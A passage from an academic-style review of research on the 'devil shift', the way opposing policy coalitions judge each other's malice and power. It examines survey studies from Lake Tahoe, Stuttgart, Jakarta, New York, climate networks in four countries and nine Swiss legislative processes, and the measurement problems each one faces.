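Fullerton and colleagues studied the Arkansas dispute over banning gender-affirming care with a different method, coding the emotions and beliefs that speakers expressed as their own separately from those they ascribed to allies and opponents. The greater share of negative emotions ascribed to opponents is only loose evidence of perceived malice, because someone who says her opponents are frightened has ascribed a negative emotion to them without calling them wicked.

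Campaigning can also easily explain the coalitions' roughly equal use of positive and negative emotions for allies. A speaker may want her audience to admire a family's courage and to worry about its distress, which would not show up in a count of heroes. Fullerton and colleagues also identify "Unifying" and "Acknowledging" strategies, which apply to opponents as well as allies, so public talk about opponents isn't always an attack.

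Their method might also partly restore the missing baseline, because a researcher could compare the beliefs opponents ascribe to a group with the beliefs the group states. The comparison would be imperfect, since a group speaking in public has reasons to make its beliefs sound reasonable.

### What texts cannot show

None of these studies can establish whether the writers believe what they write. A press officer who calls a company evil would write the same press release whether he hated the company or knew its lobbyist well and thought him decent.

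A group that changes its tone for different audiences may still be sincere. A campaigner might think that a mining company is greedy but obeys the law, and mention only the greed in a letter asking for money. The letter would be misleading, but she would believe what she wrote about the company's motives.

A defender of the bias view can reply that groups may come to believe what they keep repeating. Shanahan and colleagues cite some evidence that this happens to readers, from experiments in which stories that agreed with people's existing beliefs significantly strengthened those beliefs. Members who receive such stories every month may end up thinking worse of their opponents than the writers did. Some of those members will later join the staff. A student who joins an anti-fracking group because of its letters may be writing them ten years later, and may by then believe what she writes.

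The writers may also persuade themselves. If people find it uncomfortable to hold inconsistent attitudes, a director who has publicly called a developer a liar for years may find it easier to believe the charge than to admit that she made it for effect. The experiments on readers do not test this, so it is a conjecture.

If the reply is right, a devil shift can begin as a tactic and become a sincere mistake. A confidential survey taken years later would find people who sincerely misjudged their opponents, which would seem to support the bias view even though the misjudgment began with campaigning. The tactic could also make it harder for the leaders who started it to compromise. A leader who knows she has been exaggerating can still decide to negotiate, but members who believed her letters may see any agreement as a betrayal.

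## The view that opponents are often judged correctly

The fair-judgement view is that coalitions' descriptions of their opponents are often about right, whereas the bias and campaigning views are that coalitions describe opponents as worse than they are. No single author holds the fair-judgement view in full. It draws on the mixed evidence that Sabatier and colleagues reviewed in 1987, a theory about real conflicts of interest, and research on how hard it is to measure a lobby's influence.

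Realistic conflict theory, which the social psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Donald Campbell developed in the 1960s, traces hostility between groups to competition for something they cannot both have. If a rancher wants a valley for cattle and an environmentalist wants it for wildlife, each is a real threat to what the other cares about, and both can recognize this without any psychological bias. The theory supports the belief that opponents are hostile better than the belief that they are wicked, because honest people can also compete for the same valley.

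### Why the people involved may know best

Some opponents are powerful in ways that leave few traces. In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, Dür (2008) points out that officials may give a group what it wants before it asks. The European Commission, for example, probably anticipates how farm lobbies will react to any agricultural reform. Businesses can also influence a government simply because it wants them to invest. An environmentalist who has spent ten years watching farm reforms get weakened before they were published may understand the farmers' power better than a researcher who counts their meetings with officials.

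Some opponents also act in bad faith. Dür warns that lobbyists may give researchers strategic answers. An association may exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down so that nobody organises against it. It may also exaggerate a rival's influence to provoke a public backlash. Someone who would mislead a researcher would presumably mislead an opponent too. Dür doesn't estimate how common this is, so his warning is a reason for suspicion but not evidence that suspicion is usually correct.

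People can also miss real hostility. An essay in American Heritage argues that in 1914 Germany was determined to fight Russia, and Austria-Hungary to fight Serbia. Its author thinks a clearer understanding of how strongly the Allies opposed a German triumph might have delayed the war.

A group can judge its opponent correctly and still seem to overrate it, because being unprepared can do more harm than preparing needlessly. Sabatier and colleagues note that committing too many resources to a contest is wasteful, while committing too few leads to defeat. Suppose a conservation group can prepare for a developer's lawsuit for $20,000, and would lose a wetland it values at $1 million if it were sued unprepared. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of a lawsuit is above 2 per cent. A group that thinks the chance is 10 per cent should therefore prepare, even though it doesn't expect a lawsuit,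 and an outsider might think it has overrated the developer.

This argument justifies taking precautions, but not believing that the opponent is strong. It also fails when caution does serious harm, as it did for McClellan. And it is a weaker reason to assume malice than to assume power. A group that prepares for a lawsuit that never comes loses $20,000, but one that treats an honest developer as a liar may lose an agreement that would have saved most of the wetland.

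### Errors in both directions

People who judge their opponents fairly will still make mistakes, but they should underestimate them about as often as they overestimate them. The historical cases that Sabatier and colleagues collected include both errors. McClellan overestimated Lee, but most actors in the American Civil War seriously underestimated the other side, and in the 1950s the American secretary of state John Foster Dulles underestimated the Soviet Union's political and economic strength. Sabatier and colleagues also cite evidence that Hitler correctly assessed his opponents' strength and strategies when the Second World War began.

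Thomas Dewey underrated Harry Truman in 1948, but his mistake was understandable because the best available evidence suggested that Dewey would win. As History News Network's *Can Trump Pull Off an Upset Like Harry Truman’s in 1948?* explains, the Democrats had won four elections in a row under Franklin Roosevelt, and Truman had become president only because Roosevelt died. It seemed to be time for a change. According to Fortune (2024), the pollsters George Gallup and Archibald Crossley both stopped polling in October and projected that Dewey would win by 5 percentage points. Truman won by 4.5.

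There is some evidence that lobbyists make a similar mistake. Lyons, McKay and Reifler (2019) compared American lobbyists' accounts of their own success with what happened to the legislation, and with the average success reported by lobbyists on the same side of the issue. They found that lobbyists, especially high-status ones, overrated their success. Where one side's gain is the other's loss, a lobbyist who exaggerates her own success also understates her opponents'. That would be the reverse of the devil shift's power dimension, but it would still be a bias, so it does not fit easily with the view that opponents are judged fairly.

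We can't tell from the historical cases which error is more common. Historians remember commanders who underrated an enemy and lost. A government that spent too much on defence against a weak neighbour may never learn of its mistake, and historians are unlikely to write about it. The list therefore probably contains too many cases of underestimation. It does show that intelligent people with a great deal at stake can underestimate an opponent, which we wouldn't expect if everyone exaggerated the enemy.

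### The baseline problem

Historians can say that McClellan was wrong because they can estimate how many soldiers Lee had, and the election result settled the question about Dewey. Policy disputes have no equivalent count to serve as a baseline, and every measure a researcher could use instead can mislead.

One possible measure of actual power is the average opinion of everyone involved. Fischer and colleagues used it in Switzerland because participants may know about informal influence that can't be seen from formal powers. Averaging also reduces the effect of any one person's bias, but it does not remove a bias shared by a whole coalition, because that coalition's opinions are part of the average.

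Suppose a dispute over a mine involves two coalitions of ten people each, and half of each coalition would call the mining company influential if they judged it fairly. The company's allies judge it fairly, so five of them call it influential, but eight of its opponents do, an exaggeration of 30 percentage points. A researcher who compares the opponents' 80 per cent with the average for all 20 people, which is 65 per cent, will find an exaggeration of only 15 points. If eight of the allies had also called the company influential, the average would have been 80 per cent and the researcher would have found no exaggeration.

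Participants may also notice some kinds of influence more than others. Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021), in *Lobbying Influence*, warn that people may overrate organisations that run large advertising campaigns and overlook those that talk quietly to officials. In their survey of 312 organisations involved in Swiss energy policy, more than half received no mentions when respondents listed the influential ones, while one received 118. Reputation is therefore a poor measure of differences among the less prominent organisations. *“Being Important” or “Knowing the Important”* adds that errors in such lists are unlikely to be random, because powerful people may be better at recognising who else is powerful. If so, a simple average of the responses gives too much weight to people who know little.

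A researcher could ask neutral experts instead. They have no coalition to defend, but Dür thinks they may generalise from a few famous cases, repeat the findings of academic studies, or rely on common beliefs, such as the belief that big companies are powerful. Experts surveyed in October 1948 would have shared Dewey's opinion of Truman, who went on to win the election. Neutral experts can also be hard to find, because the people who know most about a specialised policy subsystem have often taken a side.

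Experts can also agree on the facts and disagree about what counts as influence. Dür describes an oil companies' forum that opposed a European fund to compensate for oil pollution. The fund was not created, and the forum got decisions moved to international bodies, as it wanted. One researcher nevertheless concluded in a case study that the forum had not been particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür replies that one could call a group that achieved its aims highly influential.

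The remaining option is to use the record of policy outcomes, comparing what each organisation wanted with what the government decided. This seems more objective because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the opponent, but an organisation can get what it wanted by luck or because a stronger ally secured it. An organisation can also lose and still have been influential if it prevented something worse. And a group that wins on only a fifth of the issues may have won on every issue it cared about.

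Groups that want no change also tend to win more often. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) studied 98 issues in Washington and found that 60 per cent of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. They attribute much of this to a system with a strong bias towards existing policy. A company that opposed all those changes would have won most of the time even if it had never hired a lobbyist.

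Actors with extreme aims can instead look less powerful than they are. One method measures an actor's influence by how close the final decision came to its position. When researchers applied it to the 1992 climate convention, the United States scored much lower than the European Union or Japan, and only slightly higher than the oil-exporting countries. Dür suggests that the United States may have scored low because its position was extreme. A country that moves an agreement halfway towards its position can still be further from the result than a country that already wanted that result and did nothing.

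Oeri and colleagues found that the choice between these baselines matters a great deal. They compared organisations' reputations with their success on 44 questions from two energy and climate bills and found no common trend. Organisations with larger political budgets had stronger reputations but were slightly less likely to get what they wanted, with the odds falling by about 5 per cent for each step up a seven-step budget scale. One explanation is that the first drafts of the bills already favoured rich organisations, so any change parliament made could only hurt them.

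This makes it hard to say whether an environmentalist is wrong to call a rich energy company powerful. She is probably right if power is measured by reputation, but she may well be wrong if it is measured by decisions in parliament, unless the company had already got its way before the bill arrived there. So when a study finds no exaggeration of power, the opponents may have been judged fairly, or the study's baseline may contain the same exaggeration.

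### Finding out what opponents really want

Motives are even harder to establish. Surveys usually ask people about their own aims, but Dür notes that people may misrepresent these even after a dispute has ended. They have more reason to do so if they expect to bargain. A developer who would settle for 40 houses may tell everyone, including the researcher, that he needs 80. A neighbour who believes him has exaggerated how far apart they are, but the researcher will record her as accurate. If the developer instead says he wants 40 while secretly planning 80, a neighbour who correctly suspects this will appear to have a devil shift.

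Coalitions can instead judge opponents by their conduct. If a company has twice broken a written promise to clean up a river, its opponents have good grounds for distrust, whatever it says about its values. But most conduct is more ambiguous. Dür points out that groups sometimes lobby to attract members or satisfy existing ones, so a fierce public attack may reflect a group's finances more than its feelings towards its opponents. Good conduct can mislead too, since a dishonest company may keep its promises while a regulator is watching.

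People's own reports are probably better evidence than their conduct of what they believe about a policy, but their conduct is probably better evidence of whether they will keep an agreement. A survey that measures only beliefs therefore cannot show that their opponents were wrong to distrust them.

### When each side calls the other stronger

When each side calls the other stronger, a researcher seems able to avoid the baseline problem. Dür reports an example from European trade policy, where non-governmental organisations complain that they have little influence compared with business, and business lobbyists complain that they have little compared with non-governmental organisations. If both mean the same kind of influence over the same decisions, a researcher can tell that at least one is wrong without measuring anyone's power.

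But we can't tell from the disagreement alone who is wrong. Suppose the campaigners rate business's power at 7 out of 10 and their own at 4, while business rates the campaigners at 7 and itself at 4. The campaigners think business is ahead by 3 points, and business thinks it is behind by 3. If business is in fact ahead by 3, the campaigners are right about the gap and business is wrong by 6 points. If the two are equally powerful, each is wrong by 3.

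The survey also doesn't show how large the mistakes are. The two errors must add up to at least 6 points. If business is really ahead by 5, for example, the campaigners are wrong by 2 points and business by 8, and the campaigners have underrated their opponents' lead despite their constant complaints about it.

Both sides could be right if they mean different kinds of power. Business may be thinking of newspaper coverage, where campaigners do well, while the campaigners may be thinking of private meetings with trade officials. The argument also applies only to claims about which side is more powerful, since two coalitions can each be right that the other is powerful.

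Symmetrical disagreement about malice is even weaker evidence of error, because two sides that call each other dishonest may both be right. Equal distrust between two coalitions in a survey therefore doesn't, by itself, show that either is mistaken.

### What would count against this view

The fair-judgement view would be weakened if people's opinions of an opponent depended on which side they were on, even when the opponent's record and what people knew about the opponent were the same. Simply comparing the two sides' opinions can't test this, because the sides may have had different experiences. For example, a rancher who has lost a permit to a conservation group may know things about its methods that its supporters have never seen.

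*Imagined Ideological Differences in Conflict Escalation and Resolution* describes an experiment in which pairs of people had to agree on how to divide hypothetical funds. Some pairs were told that they had political differences, though in some cases their views were actually similar. These pairs took longer to agree and thought less well of their partners than pairs who were told nothing about political differences. Where partners' views were similar, real disagreement could not explain the lower opinion. But thinking less well of a partner is much milder than thinking him evil, and the participants had no history of broken promises to consider, as real opponents may.

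Chambers and colleagues also studied partisans in real disputes. When these partisans assumed that their adversaries disagreed with their own most important values, they were inaccurate about the adversaries' actual opinions. The study judged accuracy against what the adversaries said they believed, which is a weaker check on their honesty than on their views.

A similar test for power would give members of both coalitions the same full list of an organisation's victories and defeats and ask them to rate its influence. If its opponents consistently gave higher ratings than its allies, it would be hard to argue that both groups were basing their ratings only on the record, though the allies might be the ones who were mistaken.

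## Survey tests in the United States, Indonesia, Germany and elsewhere

Surveys come closer than press releases to what people privately think of their opponents, although people may mislead researchers too.

The 200 people in the Lake Tahoe survey answered questions in 1984 about their opponents' motives, behaviour and influence on land use policy. Fischer and colleagues describe policymaking at the lake as highly adversarial until about 1987, when the parties negotiated a new management plan and began to cooperate more. Fischer and colleagues also say that respondents were wrong to doubt that their opponents had legitimate motives and behaved reasonably.

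"Evil" is a strong word for this finding, because people can think badly of an opponent's motives or conduct without thinking him wicked. A preservationist could accept that a developer has every right to seek a profit and still find him unreasonable because he sues over every ruling. She could also think his motives are bad but his conduct is correct.

The results on power may be mixed because influence over land use shows up in public records. People at the lake could find out who had won the latest ruling on a building limit, but they couldn't look up whether a developer cared about the water. They may therefore have had more chances to correct mistakes about power than mistakes about motives.

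### Judging motives in Stuttgart and Jakarta

Stuttgart 21 is a German railway project to replace Stuttgart's terminus with an underground through station. It set off mass protests in 2010, and supporters won a state referendum on it the following year. Vogeler and Bandelow (2018), in *Mutual and Self Perceptions of Opposing Advocacy Coalitions*, studied how the coalitions in this conflict perceived motives and actions, so their results concern perceived malice, not perceived power. They used a multivariate analysis, which estimates how much each characteristic matters when the others are held constant. The strongest predictor they tested for the intensity of misperception was how radical a person's beliefs about the project were.

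This fits better with the bias coming from people's beliefs than from their belonging to a group. If beliefs are the source, the more radical of two members of the same protest group should misjudge the project's supporters more. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because the most radical members may also identify most strongly with the protest.

Radicals also disagree more with their opponents than moderates do. On a scale from 0 (scrapping the station) to 10 (building it exactly as planned), a supporter might stand at 7, a moderate critic at 4 and a radical protester at 0. The radical is then 7 points from the supporter, and the moderate only 3. If the radical thinks worse of the supporter than the moderate does, her larger disagreement with him may explain part of the difference. A researcher could detect exaggeration of the supporter's beliefs by asking both critics where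 he stands. If the radical said 10, she would be wrong by 3 points, but there is no such scale for checking what she says about his motives.

One substitute is to compare how others rate a coalition with how it rates itself, but if the coalition flatters itself, the comparison overstates how harsh the others are. For example, developers might rate their own honesty at 9 out of 10 when a well-informed observer would give them 7. If their opponents rate them at 4, the opponents are too harsh by 3 points, but a researcher who uses the developers' own rating as the baseline will report an error of 5. Few people call their own motives illegitimate, so this comparison will nearly always find that opponents are too harsh.

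Vogeler and Bandelow also found that almost all the people they studied held the same policy core beliefs as most of the people around them. A protester whose friends and family also oppose the station will seldom hear a sympathetic account of why anyone supports it, which may help explain why misperceptions last. It is less useful for explaining why some people misjudge their opponents more than others do, because nearly everyone in the conflict had like-minded company.

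*Persistently Biased* (Leong, 2015) used Q methodology to study the groups opposed to letting private companies run Jakarta's water supply. In a Q study, each participant arranges a set of statements on a grid from strongest disagreement to strongest agreement. The grid usually has only a few places at each end, so participants have to decide which statements they feel most strongly about. The researcher then looks for people who arranged the whole set in similar ways and treats each cluster as a shared point of view.

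Leong found seven clusters within the anti-privatisation side and reports support for both dimensions of the devil shift, malice and power. Participants exaggerated how unreasonable their opponents were and underestimated their own side's resources relative to their opponents'. Resources are only part of power, however. A campaign with little money may still win if most of the city supports it, so a campaigner who correctly judged the companies to be richer could still be wrong to expect them to win.

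The Jakarta participants' "devil" also took three forms, which Leong calls the profiteer, who has bad motives; the Goliath, who has too much power; and the ineffectual governor, who is a failure. Merry's gun control and gun rights groups also sometimes portrayed their opponents as weak, but they did so in public messages, while the Jakarta participants held similar views themselves.

Leong argues that these beliefs are convincing in combination, which would explain why otherwise rational people hold on to unreasonable views of their opponents. For example, a campaigner who learns that a water company makes only modest profits may stop calling it a profiteer but still believe that it is too strong for the city to control. If the city then wins a concession from the company, she can blame officials for not demanding it years earlier.

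But the campaigners had real grievances. SMERU's *What next after Jakarta ends water privatization?* reports that the private companies did not solve the complex problems the public sector had faced. It also cites figures from the Amrta Institute, a water advocacy group, showing that the tariff rose about fourfold, from 1,700 rupiah per cubic metre to 7,020 in 2014. General inflation would account for some of that increase, so a campaigner who blamed it all on greed would have been exaggerating.

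Q methodology is good at identifying which views exist and how they fit together. It is not designed to measure how common they are, since a cluster can represent a few people or most of the movement. A participant's arrangement of statements also cannot show that she is wrong about a company, and the SMERU account suggests that some of the evidence would have favoured the campaigners.

### Losing in New York

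*The Space Between* (Katz, 2018) uses a survey of people involved in New York's dispute over fracking to study how they misjudge others' influence. It develops a measure of both the size and the direction of their errors, and applies it to allies as well as opponents.

Averaging a respondent's errors can hide the devil shift, because overrating opponents and underrating allies can cancel out. A campaigner against fracking might rate a gas industry association's influence at 9 out of 10, when the baseline is 7, and an environmental group on her own side at 4, when the baseline is 6. Her errors of +2 and −2 average zero, which makes her look like an excellent judge of influence, but she thinks the association is 5 points ahead of her ally when the baseline gap is only 1 point.

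Katz found that such misperceptions of relative influence were widespread. This does not by itself show that most people overrated their opponents, since underrating them is also a misperception. Misperception was most closely associated with having lost on policy and holding relatively extreme beliefs.

The link with losing could arise because defeat distorts people's judgement of the winner, or because they learn from it how strong the winner really is.

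The New York survey showed a clearer link between losing and the devil shift than studies of what groups published about fracking in the same state, which found no consistent link. On the campaigning view, the effect of losing should be clearest in public messages. The results suggest instead that defeat changes what people think of their opponents more reliably than it changes what their organisations publish. The comparison is rough because the researchers studied different people and measured different things.

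When a survey relies on people to report their own defeats, an exaggerated view of an opponent's power may also cause the reported defeats rather than result from them. Someone who already believes that the gas industry always wins, for example, will probably report more defeats. To rule this out, a researcher would have to survey the same people before and after a decision that one side lost.

Extreme beliefs predicted misperception of influence in New York and of motives and actions in Stuttgart. The simplest explanation is that strong convictions distort both judgements, but some people also tend to choose the ends of any scale. They would tick "strongly oppose" when asked about fracking or a station and "extremely influential" or "completely dishonest" when asked about their opponents, so they would look both radical and biased even if their convictions had no effect on their judgement.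 Surveys can check for this by asking the same people to rate things unrelated to the conflict.

### Opponents who stand in front of other opponents

An organisation's place in a network can also affect how powerful it looks. In *The Devil Shift and Brokerage Roles*, Gronow, Satoh and Ylä-Anttila surveyed the most important organisations in climate policymaking in Finland, Sweden, Germany and Japan. They asked each organisation which others it considered influential. They also combined each organisation's answers about climate policy into a single position and measured the distance between every pair to see who opposed whom.

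They wanted to explain why earlier tests had so often failed to find significant effects. Their suggestion is that people inflate the influence of allies as well as opponents, and that the two errors hide each other. If an environmental group overrates both an energy company and a friendly research institute by the same amount, the company will not stand out as the one it overrates. (They call the inflation of allies' influence an "angel shift", although the term usually refers to virtue.)

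Their measure of overestimation uses the chi-square test, which compares how often something happened with how often it would have happened if two things were unrelated. A simplified case has 40 organisations, half of them opponents of an energy company and half its allies. Altogether, 24 of them call the company influential. If being an opponent made no difference, we would expect 12 of the 20 opponents and 12 of the 20 allies to do so. Suppose that in fact 16 opponents and 8 allies do. For each of the four groups, the test takes the difference between the actual and the expected number, squares it and divides by the expected number:

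χ² = (16 − 12)²/12 + (8 − 12)²/12 + (4 − 8)²/8 + (12 − 8)²/8 ≈ 6.7

The last two terms are for the opponents and allies who did not name the company. If being an opponent made no difference, a result at least this large would turn up about once in 100 times. The test shows that the two sides disagree about the company, but not which side is right.

Gronow and colleagues also treat the two shifts as matters of degree. In many surveys, researchers have to choose a cutoff that separates allies from opponents. In climate policy, a trade union might support a carbon tax but oppose closing a coal mine, which makes it partly an ally of an environmental group and partly an opponent. With a continuous measure, the researchers do not have to classify the union as one or the other.

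Their main result was that respondents in all four countries overestimated opponents more when those opponents were what network researchers call gatekeepers. In this study, a gatekeeper is an opponent with ties to other opponents whom the respondent has no ties to. For instance, an environmental group might deal regularly with a steel association, which deals with cement and chemical companies that the group never meets. The group therefore sees the other side mainly through the steel association.

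To test whether this result could be due to chance, Gronow and colleagues used a form of regression called QAP. Ordinary regression assumes that observations are independent, but one organisation's opinions of 50 others are not independent of each other. QAP shuffles the organisations' places in the network many times and counts how often a random arrangement produces an association as strong as the real one.

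A group may overrate a gatekeeper because it credits the gatekeeper with everything the organisations behind it do. If the cement companies quietly persuade a minister to delay a rule, the environmental group may assume the steel association arranged it. But the group may also be partly right about the gatekeeper's power. Weber defined power as existing within a relationship, so an organisation can have more power over one opponent than over others. If the environmental group can reach the cement companies only through the steel association, the association has some power over the group that would not show up in an average of everyone's opinions.

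The averages partly reflect connections. In *Network ties, institutional roles and advocacy tactics*, Wagner, Ocelík and colleagues (2023) found that perceived influence in climate policy networks went mainly with network ties and institutional roles. They take this to mean that established organisations probably have more influence, which could hold back major changes in climate policy. Reputational power is a reasonable baseline if well-connected organisations really are more powerful. But if people simply name the organisations they deal with, it mostly measures who knows whom, and a researcher who uses it to look for errors caused by network position will have trouble separating power from connections.

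A gatekeeper in this sense differs from a policy broker. The steel association may have no interest in a compromise and may use its position to keep the two sides apart. The four-country result is about how opponents see gatekeepers, so it is not evidence of how well gatekeepers judge others. Policy brokers plausibly misjudge others less, because they talk to both coalitions and have less reason to think badly of either, but a broker who relied on one contact in each coalition could easily get a distorted picture of both.

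### What heated disputes can tell us

Most of these surveys come from environmental or infrastructure disputes that were already bitter before the research began. Leong chose Jakarta as a case of intractable opposition, and Katz placed New York within a polarised national debate about energy and the environment. Such disputes are sensible places to study the devil shift, but researchers cannot use them to estimate how common it is. If only one policy dispute in ten had a strong devil shift, researchers who chose the most bitter disputes could still find it in nearly every case.

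The choice of disputes also makes the fair-judgement view harder to assess. In a bitter conflict, people have more reason to misjudge their opponents, but their opponents are also more likely to behave badly. A quiet dispute about food labels or building standards would make a better test, because respondents would have fewer lawsuits and insults to justify calling their opponents wicked.

The climate networks are a partial exception. Gronow, Ylä-Anttila and colleagues (2019), in *Divergent neighbors*, found Sweden's network more consensual than Finland's and slightly more inclusive. Organisations overrated gatekeepers in both countries, so that error does not seem to require an especially hostile setting. Fischer and colleagues also avoided the problem in Switzerland by studying the nine most important policy processes rather than the most heated ones.

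The bias towards heated disputes has less effect on comparisons between people in the same conflict. Katz's finding that losers and people with extreme views misjudge influence more does not depend on fracking being a typical issue, although the pattern might be weaker where less is at stake. These comparisons are the most useful evidence on power. The surveys give little support to the idea that people generally overrate their opponents' power, and more to the idea that certain people overrate certain opponents.

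The results on malice agree more closely, but that may be partly because researchers are so likely to find an error when they compare perceptions of people's motives with those people's own accounts. The findings on exaggerated differences in belief are more secure, since researchers can at least ask both sides what they think about the policy.

The table includes the Swiss and Swedish surveys for comparison.

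| Study | Conflict | Who took part | What they judged | Result on power | Result on malice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabatier and colleagues | Land use and water quality at Lake Tahoe | 200 people involved in policy | Opponents' motives, behaviour and influence | Mixed | Respondents questioned opponents' motives and reasonableness |
| Leong | Private water supply in Jakarta | Groups opposed to privatisation | Both sides' resources, opponents' reasonableness | Participants underrated their own side's resources compared with opponents' | Participants exaggerated opponents' unreasonableness |
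| Vogeler and Bandelow | Stuttgart 21 railway project | People in the opposing coalitions | Motives and actions | Not the subject of the study | Misperception strongest among people with radical beliefs |
| Katz | Fracking in New York | People involved in the policy debate | Influence of opponents and allies | Misperception widespread, and most closely linked to losing and extreme beliefs | Not the subject of the measure |
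| Gronow and colleagues | Climate policy in Finland, Sweden, Germany and Japan | The most important organisations in each country | Which organisations were influential | Respondents overrated opponents who were gatekeepers | Not the subject of the measure |
| Fischer and colleagues | Nine policy processes in Switzerland | 212 interviews | Other actors' power and beliefs | No significant average exaggeration | More evidence of exaggeration than on power |
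| Nilsson and colleagues | Large carnivores in Sweden | Members of regional wildlife committees | Power of their own and the opposing coalition | Exaggeration more marked between coalitions that differed in beliefs than in identity | Not measured |

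## The comparison of nine Swiss policy processes

Fischer and colleagues describe their Swiss study, published online in 2015, as the first statistical test of the devil shift across policy fields. They found stronger evidence that opponents exaggerate each other's malice than that they exaggerate each other's power. This difference cannot come from studying different people or disputes, because both were measured in the same interviews. But the way the researchers measured malice would have produced much of the difference even if nobody had misjudged anyone.

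### Nine laws and 212 interviews

The researchers started with the 342 laws and constitutional amendments that the Swiss parliament dealt with between October 2001 and October 2006. They asked 187 experts on Swiss politics, including officials, journalists and professors, to rate the importance of each, and 87 replied. The researchers then chose nine processes from the top of the list, including a law on nuclear power, a reform of public pensions and Switzerland's participation in the Schengen and Dublin agreements on borders and asylum.

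Each process involved 20 to 26 organisations, such as parties, trade unions, business associations, federal offices and cantons. The researchers interviewed one representative of each, 212 in all, mostly between February and July 2008. They looked for the person who could best speak for the organisation. The answers are therefore less useful for separating the bias view from the campaigning view, because a party official may describe an opponent to a researcher much as he would to party members.

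To find out who opposed whom, the researchers asked each representative which organisations had wanted similar or different things from the law. A computer program then sorted the organisations into groups whose members, as far as possible, agreed with each other and disagreed with everyone else. Within each group, the researchers kept only the organisations that worked together directly or through a common partner. This left 142 organisations in coalitions. The researchers treated the other 70, which had no coalition, as having no opponents, but still used their opinions to calculate each organisation's power.

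### Why Switzerland was a hard case

As Sabatier argued, Switzerland's need for broad consent gives coalitions a reason to limit the devil shift. Fischer and colleagues therefore argue that if the devil shift appears even there, it probably also appears, and more strongly, in more adversarial countries.

Switzerland may not have been such a hard case by then. Sciarini, Fischer and Traber (2015), in *Political Decision-Making in Switzerland*, describe a consensus system that had changed considerably by the early 2000s, with more conflict and less stable coalitions. In the pension reform, for example, Fischer (2012) estimated in *Dominance or challenge?*, a paper from the same research project, that three coalitions held 36, 33 and 31 per cent of the power. The Left lost in parliament but then defeated the reform in a referendum, and a later attempt at reform also failed. Choosing the most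 important laws probably also favoured contested ones.

The argument also works in only one direction. Exaggeration should be less likely in Switzerland than in the United States, so finding that the Swiss exaggerate their opponents' malice would be a reason to expect the same of Americans. But failing to find that the Swiss exaggerate their opponents' power is only a weak reason to doubt that Americans do, because a bias can be absent where it is unlikely and still be common elsewhere.

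### How they measured the two errors

For power, the researchers gave each representative a list of the organisations in the process and asked which had been "very influential". They compared the answers of an organisation's opponents with the answers of everyone:

devil shift in power if *Pp*(a→b) > *Pr*(b)

Here *Pp*(a→b) is the power that actor a sees in its opponent b, and *Pr*(b) is b's real power. The study used reputational power, the share of all representatives who called b very influential, as a baseline for real power. Because a single answer can only be 0 or 1, the study averaged the answers of all of b's opponents before comparing them with this baseline.

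Their example is the centre-right Radical Democratic Party in the pension reform. Of all the representatives, 87 per cent called the party very influential, compared with 100 per cent of those from the opposing Left. The party's score for power is therefore 1.00 − 0.87 = 0.13.

For malice, they compared how far apart two actors' beliefs seemed with how far apart they were:

devil shift in malice if *BDp*(a→b) > *BDr*(a→b)

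*BDp* is the difference in beliefs that *a* perceives between itself and *b*. It equals 1 if *a* said the two had wanted different things and 0 if *a* said they had wanted similar things. *BDr* is the real difference, which the researchers estimated from other questions. They picked four to seven issues in each process and asked every representative how satisfied their organisation was with the solution to each, from 1 (fully satisfied) to 4 (not satisfied at all). They added up the differences between two organisations' answers and divided the sum by its largest possible value.

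Suppose a trade union and an employers' association give answers on five issues that differ by 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0 points, for a total of 7. Answers can differ by at most 3 points on each issue, so the largest possible total is 15. The real difference is therefore 7/15, or about 0.47.

In the pension reform, the real difference between the Left and the Radical Democrats was 0.45 on this measure. The Left perceived a difference of 0.89 on average, meaning about nine in ten of its answers put the Radical Democrats on the other side. The Radical Democrats' score for malice is therefore 0.89 − 0.45 = 0.44.

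The score counts only exaggerated disagreement, so it would miss a trade unionist who knew exactly what the Radical Democrats wanted but wrongly thought they were liars.

### The results by process

The table gives the average score for each process. A positive number means opponents overestimated an organisation's power or its difference from them, and a negative number means they underestimated it. "Socioeconomic" marks the processes the researchers classed as traditional conflicts between Left and Right over money and the role of the state.

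| Process | Type of conflict | Members in each coalition | Power | Malice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cuts | Socioeconomic | 1, 6, 8 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Fiscal equalisation between cantons | Socioeconomic | 5, 8 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Telecommunications | Socioeconomic | 1, 4, 13 | −0.04 | 0.31 |
| Pensions | Socioeconomic | 4, 5, 6 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Nuclear energy | Socioeconomic | 3, 7, 9 | −0.07 | 0.24 |
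| Free movement of persons with new EU members | Other | 2, 3, 16 | −0.11 | 0.23 |
| Road and rail fund | Other | 1, 1, 1, 10 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Schengen and Dublin agreements | Other | 3, 13 | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| Law on foreigners | Other | 5, 7 | −0.07 | 0.09 |

The averages for power ran from −0.11 to 0.08. None was significantly above zero, and three were significantly below it, so in those processes opponents looked weaker to each other than to everyone else. The averages for malice ran from 0.09 to 0.40 and were significantly above zero in seven of the nine processes. The exceptions were the Schengen and Dublin agreements and the law on foreigners. Across all nine processes, the average was −0.02 for power and 0.25 for malice.

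The result on power fits poorly with the claim that people remember defeats better than victories. Some of the decisions were several years old by the time of the interviews, so if the claim were right, memories of victory should have faded more and made opponents seem stronger.

The two results are easy to confuse. In *Politicians’ distorted perceptions*, a summary for the institute where Fischer worked, Jordi (2016) begins by reporting that political actors tend to see their opponents as more influential than they are, and that the researchers had shown this even in Switzerland. He explains only later that the evidence on influence was less conclusive and that some actors underestimated their opponents’ influence.

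Some of these averages also depend on very few people. In the process on Schengen and Dublin, 13 of the 16 organisations belonged to one coalition, so all 13 scores came from the answers of the same three opponents. In the process on the road and rail fund, ten organisations' scores came from three "coalitions" of one member each. The researchers' significance tests treat each organisation's score as independent evidence. But if one of the three opponents in the Schengen and Dublin process judged the whole majority harshly, all 13 scores would rise together. The tests therefore make the averages in lopsided processes look more certain than they are.

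### Who is misjudged

An average of zero can hide differences, since opponents might overrate some organisations and underrate others. Fischer and colleagues therefore used regression to estimate how an organisation's score varied with its characteristics and the process it took part in. They compared parties and interest groups with a reference group of mainly government bodies, along with cantons and scientific experts.

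| Characteristic | Change in power score | Change in malice score |
|---|---|---|
| Political party | +0.10 (significant) | +0.11 (significant) |
| Interest group | +0.05 | +0.10 (significant) |
| Reputational power, from 0 to 1 | −0.01 | +0.26 (significant) |
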